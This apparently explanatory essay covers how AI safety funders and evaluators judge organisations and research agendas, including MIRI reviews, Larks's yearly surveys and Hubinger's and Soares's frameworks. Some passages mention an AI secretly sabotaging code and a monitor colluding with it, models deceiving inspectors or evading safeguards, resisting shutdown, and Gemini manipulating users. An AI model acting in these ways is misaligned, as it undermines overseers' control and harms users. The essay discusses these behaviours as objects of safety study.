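# Public evaluation of AI safety organisations and research agendas

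## How AI safety research is funded and judged today

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts against its makers' intentions. AI companies and universities do part of this work. Much of the rest happens in nonprofit organisations that depend on a few very wealthy donors and on the professional grantmakers who advise those donors. These grantmakers form detailed opinions about which organisations do good work, but keep most of them private. A public evaluation, by contrast, is a published judgement of a named organisation or research agenda, with reasons given so that outsiders can check it. A research agenda is a set of linked research questions and a claim about how answering them would reduce risk from AI.

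The organisations do different things. Redwood Research and FAR.AI do technical research on AI systems, and METR tests what those systems can do. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, works on policy. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. BlueDot Impact runs courses for people who want to enter the field, and MATS places trainees with experienced mentors. A grantmaker funding all of these from one budget has to compare a technical paper with a briefing for ministers or a class of graduates.

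### Models, companies and research groups

The word "evaluation" is confusing here because in AI it usually means testing a model. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes an example of such testing. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

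Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, notes that Google was then the only major AI company to track manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework. This touches on Google's safety practices, which include whether it has a sound policy for such risks and follows it.

Founders Pledge judged that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, is good at its job and should get more money, and gave it a grant of $500,000. Judging FAR.AI is different from judging the AI models it tests, so a damning result for Gemini can reflect well on FAR.AI.

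### Three terms and a small example

Suppose that a research group has $900,000 and asks a donor for another $100,000. It wants to test whether one AI system can catch another that is sabotaging the computer code it writes. (The group and its figures are invented.)

The group's *theory of change* is the steps by which it expects the work to do good. The group runs the test and publishes a monitoring method, an AI company adopts the method, and the company then catches sabotage it would otherwise have missed. Any step can fail. For example, the test might be excellent, but no company might ever use the method.

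Suppose a group has received $900,000 and a donor is considering giving it another $100,000, the *marginal donation*. The first $900,000 may have paid for the founders' best idea. The next $100,000 might pay for repeating that work on a stronger model, which could be worth a lot, or for a nicer office. Dividing the group's past achievements by its past spending shows the average return, but the donor's decision depends on what the next $100,000 would achieve.

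*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the gift or the work. If a group finds a method that a company's own researchers would have found six months later, the group's work made the method available six months earlier. If another funder would have paid for a project that a donor supports with $100,000, the gift frees that funder's money for its next-best project, and the gift's impact depends on what that project is. Giving more to a group with an excellent record can therefore achieve little.

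### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, gives $400 million for 2025, which its compiler added up from the public grants of two of Coefficient Giving's funds. The two figures probably differ because they are based on different definitions of the field.

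The table compares it with the other main funders. The Long-Term Future Fund's total comes from EA Funds, which ran the fund. The other sums come from the bulletin, whose compiler warns that many are best guesses.

| Funder | AI safety giving | How it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | A staff member investigates and usually one other person signs off |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million in 2025 | Staff recommend grants to major donors and run funds of their own |
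| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million in 2025 | A panel of recommenders and an algorithm, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Manifund | about $6 million in 2025 | "Regrantors" with budgets to give away make independent decisions |
| Long-Term Future Fund | just under $35 million from 2017 to 2026 | Fund managers assessed applications, mostly for small and early projects |

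The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm to turn its recommenders' opinions into sums of money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each recommender specifies a marginal value function for every application, describing how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the value falls as the group gets more. The algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn and allots money on behalf of each, using that person's functions. This lets a recommender indicate that a group badly needs $200,000 but has little use for $2 million, which a single score out of ten would not allow.

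Funders vary widely in how much they let outsiders see. Manifund's platform is the most open; the bulletin says "everything is public" there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommended grants, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the nine of its twelve recommenders who agreed to be identified. Longview is the least open. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for one of its funds, explains that reports on its private funds go only to donors, which lets those funds support confidential or riskier projects.

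### One application, from submission to decision

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas for technical proposals. The funder starred its favourites and said it would set a high bar for a few others. It admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew, and did not claim that these were objectively the most important.

She then wrote a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. If the reply was encouraging, she sent her research plans, timeline, budget and a description of her organisation. For a small grant, the funder would probably need only a short video call before deciding. A larger grant meant more discussion of the funder's biggest doubts. The funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and paid only after legal checks.

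Funders make their judgement between the call and the decision. According to an older Open Philanthropy guide, the investigator writes up the case for the grant to discuss it with colleagues. This write-up is internal, although it is the document an outside donor would most like to read.

An outsider can see the call, with its research areas and timetable, and some of the grants that follow. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of grants but leaves some out. If the researcher were not on the list, a reader could not tell whether the funder had found her research weak, had thought it sound but outside its plans, had never heard from her, or had given her a grant it did not list. The funder's private judgement can also influence other funders. In a separate call for work on AI governance, Coefficient Giving told applicants that more than twenty other philanthropists wanted to hear about the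 grants it recommends.

The process has since become faster. By autumn 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The public explanation for each grant is about one sentence long, so outsiders cannot check the internal reasoning, however good it may be.

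Some funders publish reasons for their grants. Founders Pledge wrote about a paragraph on each of its five AI grants from the first half of 2026, giving the amount, the case for the grant and the expected effect. The paragraphs don't include reservations about the grantees or any groups that Founders Pledge considered and refused, so a donor can learn from them why FAR.AI looked good but not how it compared with other candidates.

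### GiveWell and the general charity raters

People who want something better usually point to GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell looks for health programmes that researchers have already tested in randomised trials. These trials choose at random which villages receive, say, insecticide-treated bed nets, so researchers can attribute a later difference in child deaths to the nets. GiveWell's analysts then work out what a particular charity spends to deliver a net, adjust for malaria rates where the charity works and for how many families use the nets, and divide the cost by the deaths averted. If a net cost $5 and every 1,000 nets averted one death, averting a death would cost $5,000. These inputs are made up, but GiveWell's real estimates for its top charities also run to thousands of dollars.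 GiveWell publishes the calculation with the evidence and its own doubts, so a reader who disputes an input can change it and see how much the result changes.

Large donors trust GiveWell's recommendations. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its funding commitment for them that year to $1 billion. But GiveWell's method starts from an outcome that researchers can count, and nobody can run a trial on a catastrophe that has not happened. AI safety could most directly borrow the method's last step, publishing the reasoning.

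General charity raters offer less. Charity Navigator, an American site that rates thousands of nonprofits, had no score in its entry *Ai Safety Limited* as of January 2025. This is a weak example, because the entry listed neither a mission nor a website, and California listed the organisation as delinquent in its registration. It may never have been a working research group. Charity Navigator's standard reasons for a missing impact score are more informative: the site may have no data on the charity or no algorithm for its kind of programme, or the charity may not provide direct services or may not rely heavily on individual donors. Several of these could apply to a research laboratory funded by a few large grants. The laboratory might still earn a rating based only on its accounts and governance, but that rating would not measure the quality of its research.

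### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Keeping evaluations private was defensible for years because the main donors employed the evaluators and so had little need for published judgements. In 2026, a large new group of possible donors appeared who do not employ evaluators.

Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion, and soon afterwards it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. Its seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which suggests how concentrated the field's money is.) By late October the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price (Sataua 2026,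 *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). On 18 November, the day before trading began, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. At that price the pledge was worth $112 billion.

No charity has this money yet. Canelakes's *Voluntary, revocable* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give or to whom, and they may have to hold their shares for up to 365 days. For most other holders the maximum is 180 days, although The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

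Canelakes cites an estimate that Anthropic employees have also pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at a share price of $95. Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the close on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, explains that because the fund is a company and not a foundation, it is not legally required to file the public tax returns that foundations must.

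No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share, and one of Anthropic's early commitments was $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. But even one per cent of the founders' pledge, at the listing price, is $1.12 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

Few people are able to assess where such sums should go. The bulletin's estimates for eleven funders add up to about 110 full-time staff, who expected to move around $1.8 billion in 2026, or about $16 million each. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for trainees who would help lead that team's grant investigations. EA Funds instead sees a shortage of organisations able to hire people and run projects, and it has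 started a Transformative AI Fund to seed new ones, typically with grants below $150,000. If EA Funds is right, donors will face many young groups with hardly any record to judge, which will make assessment even harder.

Smaller donors, meanwhile, have lost some of the guidance they had. Giving What We Can, a charity that checks whether a fund's grantmaking deserves donors' trust, describes its position in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It had recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund for reducing catastrophic risks, but both closed in 2026. It decided that its assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund could not carry over to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope.

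## Judging an organisation by the research it has produced

A donor who cannot ask a grantmaker can still read what an organisation has published. Evaluators have worked this way since the field was tiny. They pick a period, usually a year or two, collect what the organisation produced in it, and have people who know the subject judge whether the work is good and whether it bears on the risk from AI. Then they set that judgement against what the organisation spent. (Surveys that only map who works on which agenda stop before this comparison.)

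Several evaluators have judged the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley, by its research. Holden Karnofsky tried a version of this in 2012, Open Philanthropy did it in 2016, and the pseudonymous writer Larks did it every year from 2016 to 2021. Readers can compare these verdicts with what MIRI did next.

### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its staff argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably wipe out humanity unless its makers gave it the right goals, and they wanted to work out a theory of such "Friendly" goals in advance. GiveWell's readers kept asking whether to support the institute. In an early answer on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), Karnofsky said that AI carried enormous risks but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He gave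 his full reasons in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

Karnofsky had read most of the institute's public arguments, interviewed its staff and debated with its supporters, though he used only public information in the post. He remarked that the institute produced few publications per person, and with little research to read, he mostly judged its reasoning and management. In an earlier conversation transcribed by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter, conceded that it was hard to value safety tools so long before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this difficulty was exactly his issue.

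He had three objections to the institute's argument:

- **Untested theory.** Suppose the institute built its machine and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof that its goals were safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment, and by the institute's own account a small error could be fatal.
- **Tools and agents.** Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. Karnofsky called this a *tool*: it calculates which action would score best and displays the answer. An *agent* calculates the action and carries it out. He thought that even very advanced AI could run as a tool, that this would be much safer, and that the institute had hardly considered it.
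- **Too many assumptions.** The institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a rather specific way. He put the chance that the idea of "Friendly" goals would end up meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant above 90%.

He was blunter about the organisation. Someone stole $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He said it had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals that outsiders could hold it to, and that much of its effort went into work that seemed remote from AI. In an interview with Karnofsky (2011), for example, staff described a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on topics such as diet.

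GiveWell did not recommend the institute, and Karnofsky thought that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He suggested that donors who cared about human extinction set money aside for other groups. He rejected the argument, often made by supporters, that the stakes justified a gift even if the chance of success was tiny, and pointed out that the institute's own leading figures rejected it too. He said that better achievements, better endorsements or a convincing official reply might change his mind, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of such a reply.

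Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had seen a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In his reply, he accepted much of the criticism of its management but defended its argument. He wrote that designing a safe tool would take the same expertise as designing a safe agent, and that agents would be so useful that someone would build them. If six teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He added that the institute wanted to gather experts on AI risk in general, so its work did not depend on one specific scenario. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission weakened his specific criticisms but raised the standard the team had to meet.

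The institute's staff disagreed about how much its progress had depended on money. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser listed recent reforms, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, wrote that they could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted this, because many of the reforms had cost very little. He recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky clarified that he could not run the institute himself, and that it had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors had kept giving. The record of past work was not much help to a donor in 2012, who was funding the new management, because most of the evidence was about the previous management.

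The institute's position on tools and agents has held up better than Karnofsky's objection to it. AI companies now sell systems that write and run code, operate websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A system administrator who commented in 2012 had predicted roughly this from his own work, where he let a program act without asking him once it reliably gave the right answer. Karnofsky's doubts about theory without experiment have held up better, since safety researchers now learn a great deal by testing real models.

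When he advised donors not to fund MIRI, he also missed one of its effects, which he could not have found by reading papers. Open Philanthropy, which he went on to lead and which is the field's largest funder, later wrote that conversations between its staff and MIRI had contributed to its decision to look into AI risk.

### Open Philanthropy's review of five papers

By 2016 MIRI had technical research to judge. Most of it belonged to the Agent Foundations agenda, a mathematical study of how a highly reliable reasoner would work. Much of it was about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too laborious to check. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7.

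Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. The selection favoured work by newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would contribute. This was a sensible way to assess the value of additional funding, but it made the five results a poor basis for estimating MIRI's average output per dollar.

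The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", had no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to discuss it. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three completed papers without the reviewers' names.

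Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Based on the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data.

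Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year. Most of its reasons for giving anything did not concern the five papers. It credited MIRI with describing early, and in detail, the problem of giving AI the right values. MIRI had also inspired other researchers, helped to start two other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, and spent a lot of time on the review. Another reason was that Open Philanthropy was not sure its verdict on the research was right.

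MIRI (2016) said the grant and a $300,000 gift from another donor would help it double its research team again, as long as other donors continued their support.

### Can outsiders judge unconventional research?

Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews contained little information about that progress.

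To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a busy academic would be unimpressed 90% of the time if MIRI had made no real progress, and 80% of the time even if it had made a lot. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of progress only from 50% to about 47% after one unimpressed review. Eight independent reviews of this kind would lower it to about 28%. But the reviews would not be independent if all eight academics were missing the same background knowledge.

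A group with no results to show could also predict that experts would be persuaded if they gave its work the time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, made this point to MIRI around the time of the review. The commenter wrote that such a promise did not easily justify a turnover of $2 million a year.

The review contains some evidence on both sides. The only reviewer of a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks mathematical proofs thought it was impressive work that few computer scientists could have done. So an outsider could recognise quality in a MIRI paper, at least when it fitted an established field. On the other hand, Paul Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested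 that he might simply understand the problems better. But people who spend years on a problem also tend to have found it promising to begin with.

I think the objection that no outsider can judge the work is a good reason to distrust a quick negative verdict, but not to donate. A donor who accepts it has to rely on insiders, and needs some other reason to trust them.

### The larger grant of 2017

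A year later, a machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction for Open Philanthropy and was very positive. This review was harder for either side to dismiss, because the researcher cared about AI safety and was regarded as outstanding by the wider field. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described as by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received.

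One enthusiastic review is weak evidence that a whole agenda is good, especially if the funder has long been looking for a qualified reviewer who is enthusiastic. After receiving such a review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given its advisers' combined opinions, but it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It also gave a reason for the larger grant that was unrelated to the research. Because it had made several other AI grants since 2016, it worried less that a large sum would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. An outsider who took the larger grant as a sign of better research would therefore have been partly wrong.

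| Award | Amount | Per year | What mainly decided it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 | Doubts about the papers, set against MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | One very positive review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | The combined judgements of a committee |

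Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant in addition to the 2017 one. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and had based the amount on its committee's combined judgements. An outsider could no longer have repeated the 2016 exercise, because MIRI had announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new results private.

MIRI's later history fits the sceptics' view better than the optimists', though it does not settle the matter. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Those projects were mostly secret, so their failure is weak evidence about the five papers. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, and it was still raising money in 2025. Deep learning has produced all of today's most capable AI systems, and the advisers expected Agent Foundations to help least in that situation.

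### Larks's yearly reviews

Larks applied the method to the whole field. He compared his role to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies on behalf of investors. Each year he judged what each organisation had produced and compared it with its budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. He then compared its reserves with the next year's budget to see how urgently it needed money.

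In 2018 Larks calculated reserves by dividing an organisation's cash and grants by the part of next year's budget that nobody had yet committed to fund. For example, a hypothetical group with $3 million in hand and a $2.5 million budget, of which a funder has promised $1 million, has to find $1.5 million a year, so its reserves would last two years. Larks thought one year was usually plenty of time to raise more. He called his figures only suggestive, since some organisations were much more open about their finances than others.

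He read the papers himself and wrote a few sentences on most of them, often including a criticism. He listed papers with authors from several organisations under the first author's organisation. In 2017 he also asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written a paper anyway, a simple test of counterfactual impact. He mostly ignored outreach because it was hard to measure and to attribute.

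Larks, working alone, could not review everything. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, published so much that he covered only a sample, whereas he would have reviewed all the work of a group with a single report. Readers pointed out some of the omissions. One asked why he had twice left out infra-Bayesianism, a theory that MIRI had listed among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks agreed that it probably belonged under MIRI.

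Larks's recommendations were openly subjective. In an early edition he admitted that he had again failed to "reduce charity selection to a science", so he used his judgement to weigh each group's productivity against its resources. He called MIRI a long shot but basically irreplaceable, and singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for how much it produced on roughly a tenth of others' budgets. In 2020 he wrote his conclusions in a simple letter code so that readers would form their own opinions first.

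The EA Newsletter reported that the 2017 edition of Larks' review was the most upvoted post in the history of the effective altruism forum. That popularity does not show that the review's judgements were right. Flint's *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for reading the papers instead of counting them, but argued that it was very hard to tell which ones had really advanced the field, even with years of hindsight on research from 2012.

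Larks also held back some of his criticism. In 2018 he wrote that the field produced a considerable amount of low-quality work and that peer review was extremely bad at catching it. He thought there was a case for criticising weak papers publicly, but he did not want to act alone, so he largely kept to the custom of ignoring them. A donor who found no mention of a paper therefore could not tell whether Larks had thought it bad or had never read it. Anonymous critics broke with this custom in 2023.

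### Work that leaves no papers, and money that isn't needed

MIRI was hard for Larks to judge because it kept its research secret and published almost nothing in 2018. He could see good reasons for the secrecy, since some safety research might also help people build dangerous AI, but a group that had produced nothing would look the same from outside. He suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. That might work, but small donors would again be relying on a private judgement.

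A list of papers also leaves out valuable work that isn't secret. In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford University, partly so that its founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a job at Google DeepMind. If he then improved the company's decisions, that would not count towards the centre's output. The same is true when one group trains a researcher whom another hires, or when private advice leads a company to change a model.

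Another problem with the comparison with budgets is that it gives an average. Flint noted that, according to Larks's coded conclusions, much of the best research in 2020 came from large, well-funded organisations that did not need or could not accept more money.

Open Philanthropy came closer to judging what extra funding would achieve in 2016, when it asked MIRI what it would do with more money. With a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, MIRI could have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Once it also had two years of reserves, it would have spent any further money on prizes for solving open problems. The value of a donation therefore depended on how much MIRI had already raised, which could not be learned from its past papers.

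Larks stopped after the 2021 edition, although a reader asked for a 2022 one. He does not seem to have given a public reason, but the last edition suggests two. He apologised in it for cutting corners because of his job and other demands on his time. He also had so many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation he reviewed. Meanwhile, the field had grown a lot since 2016, and he was still doing all the reading himself.

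That last edition also included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose research had impressed Larks in the past. He reviewed its new papers and liked several. He also reported that the university had banned the institute from fundraising, for reasons he did not know exactly, which made it very difficult to assess. The institute closed in April 2024. A donor who read only the reviews of its papers would have missed the warning in the paragraph about its finances.

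## Testing the assumptions behind a research agenda

In 2016, the main doubt of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI's research agenda was whether it would help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI, and five better papers from MIRI would not have answered that doubt.

An evaluator of a research agenda has to ask whether anyone would be safer if all of its papers were true. This differs from reviewing a single paper, which involves checking whether its claims are true and new. A group can publish careful, original work for years in support of a plan that cannot succeed, because the plan depends on a false assumption about future AI systems that none of the papers examines.

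### What an evaluator has to find out

An evaluator needs five pieces of information and often has to gather them from papers, blog posts and conversations. The example here is again the invented group that wants to test whether one AI system can catch another sabotaging the code it writes.

1. The failure the agenda targets. An AI system that works as a programmer at an AI company secretly plants flaws in the company's code.
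2. The assumptions about future AI systems. The group assumes that the monitoring system will be clever enough to recognise sabotage, that it will not join in, and that AI programmers will still write code a monitor can follow.
3. The result that would count as success. For example, the monitor catches 95% of the flaws that hostile testers plant and wrongly flags no more than 1% of honest changes.
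4. The people who would use the result. Here they are the company's security staff, who would have to accept slower and more expensive programming.
5. The finding that should end the work. If the monitor catches half as many flaws with each new generation of AI programmers, even though the monitor improves too, it will fail when the company needs it most.

Before a research group has any results, it should state which finding would lead it to end the work, because once it has results it can explain almost any disappointing one as a reason for another year of funding.

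### Hubinger's four criteria

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, made an early attempt to put many plans through the same test. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked four questions about each proposal:

- *Outer alignment*: if the system really pursued the objective its makers train it on, would people like the result?
- *Inner alignment*: will the training produce a system that actually pursues this objective?
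- *Training competitiveness*: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train a system this way without losing the lead?
- *Performance competitiveness*: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

He included the two questions about competitiveness because a plan to do nothing would be quite safe but would not help. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) kept both and renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

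One of the proposals was to train AI agents in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, and then to look inside the resulting model for signs of deception. Hubinger worried that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with people, which would be a failure of outer alignment. On inner alignment, he thought the inspection could plausibly catch a system that had learned a slightly wrong goal, but probably not one actively trying to trick its inspectors. Training in such a complicated environment could cost much more than training a model on text. It might also be hard to design an environment that rewards every skill people would want the system to have.

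Hubinger did not rank the 11 proposals, and he warned that their inventors might describe them differently. His criteria cover the second of the five items, the assumptions, very well, but they don't cover what finding should make researchers give up on a proposal.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, was much harsher in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He went through about a dozen plans and asked whether each, if it achieved its own aims, would solve the problem he expected to kill everyone.

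Soares expected that at some point an AI system's abilities would suddenly extend to many new areas, but the good behaviour its makers had trained into it would not. He called this the "sharp left turn" and compared it to human evolution. Evolution shaped people to have children, but human abilities later advanced rapidly through culture and technology, and people invented birth control.

This test separates how likely an agenda is to work from how much of the problem it would solve if it did, two judgements that donors easily confuse. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was studying "natural abstractions", the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts. If so, people might be able to find familiar concepts inside an AI. Soares did not expect this to work, but he praised it because success would solve a big part of the problem. He was less impressed by Eric Drexler's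 plan to divide AI into narrow services, which Soares saw as an attempt to avoid the problem. He supported more work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, but doubted that it would be enough by itself. In his view, the tools would have to keep working after the turn, and people would have to understand the system well enough to redirect it.

Soares's verdicts depend heavily on whether the sharp left turn will happen. He imagined an opponent who argues that every step of training makes a system slightly more capable and slightly better behaved. Soares replied that many of an AI's gains would come from outside its training, much as people learn from textbooks and not only from their genes. If the opponent is right, some of the plans Soares dismissed might be enough.

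The evidence since then fits the opponent somewhat better. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, although the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. But Soares need not change his mind, because he said in 2022 that his view did not predict much further evidence in advance. That makes his view hard for a donor to use, because even if it is correct, the donor can't expect to find out in time.

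Soares also wrote most of the conversations himself and did not show them to most of the people he portrayed. He complained that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wanted to develop truthful AI, was failing to engage with the hard problem. A survey published later that year carried a correction from Cotton-Barratt, who said the project was meant to make society better at dealing with hard challenges in general, not to solve that problem. To avoid judging an agenda against a problem it does not target, an evaluator should first check the five items with its authors.

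### The surveys of the field

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours on their 2022 survey, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, and gave an opinion on most of the approaches they described. They said many of these opinions would be easy to overturn, but they often named the assumption behind an opinion, so readers can now check some of them.

Beth Barnes was working on tests of whether AI models were close to being able to seek power successfully. Larsen thought there was about a 70% chance that AI abilities would jump too quickly for such tests to help. Lifland was very excited about the project because researchers had so little evidence about how much current models understood of their own situation. The project grew into METR, which is now famous for its graph of AI progress. AI abilities have so far grown steadily enough to measure,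 so Larsen's main reason for doubt looks weaker now.

Lifland, who used to work at Ought, broke his assessment of its agenda into three estimates. Ought wanted AI companies to supervise how a system reaches an answer, step by step, instead of rewarding it for the final result. Lifland estimated a 10% chance that such systems could compete with ordinary ones. If they could, he gave a 3% chance that they would be substantially safer while being just as capable. If both were true, he gave a 1% chance that Ought would build advanced AI or strongly influence whoever did. Multiplying the three gives a 0.003% chance that all of this would happen. The estimates were quick guesses, but a reader who thinks the 3% should be 30% can see that the result would be ten times higher.

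The *Shallow review* series covers much more, with much less evaluation. Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) listed as many active agendas as possible. Most entries included a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, such as whether the group kept its work secure and was committed to the common good. Leech answered every criterion with a question mark, to remind readers how little people in the field often know about each other.

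*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) took about an hour per entry. The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), took about two hours per entry and notes that its authors are not specialists in almost any of the subjects. Many entries give the agenda's theory of change, published criticisms and a "target case", meaning how bad a situation the work is supposed to handle. The project's *Methodology* explains that the reviewers also guessed which of a list of alignment problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the problem that an AI with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown.

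A few entries come close to testing assumptions. Most AI companies try to make models safe by observing their behaviour and repeatedly adjusting it. According to Arb Research, this approach assumes that AI develops smoothly, that models can't deceive people well without practice, and that training for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour. Researchers working on AI "control" make the opposite assumption, that an AI is actively trying to get around its safeguards, and ask how people could still get useful work out of it. A donor can learn from these two entries why the agendas differ, but not which one to fund.

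| Work | What it covers | Does it judge? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | 11 proposals for building safe AI | Yes, on four criteria, but without a ranking |
| Soares | About a dozen plans | Yes, mainly on whether they address one problem |
| Larsen and Lifland | Most of the technical field in 2022 | Yes, with an opinion on most approaches |
| The *Shallow review* series | About 70 agendas in the 2025 edition | Hardly; it describes agendas and collects others' criticisms |

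The series also has a "graveyard" of agendas that nobody is working on any more. The entries for active agendas have no line for what finding should lead researchers to abandon them.

### A worked example: sparse autoencoders

Larsen and Lifland noted that all 11 of Hubinger's proposals relied on interpretability to prevent deception. A failure of interpretability would therefore threaten all of them. One interpretability method, the *sparse autoencoder*, has been tested enough for an evaluator to follow its whole history.

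A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. It would be convenient if each number stood for one idea, but a single number usually responds to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simple network that tries to untangle them. It turns the activations, x, into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero. Then it uses f to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training tries to make this sum small:

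‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

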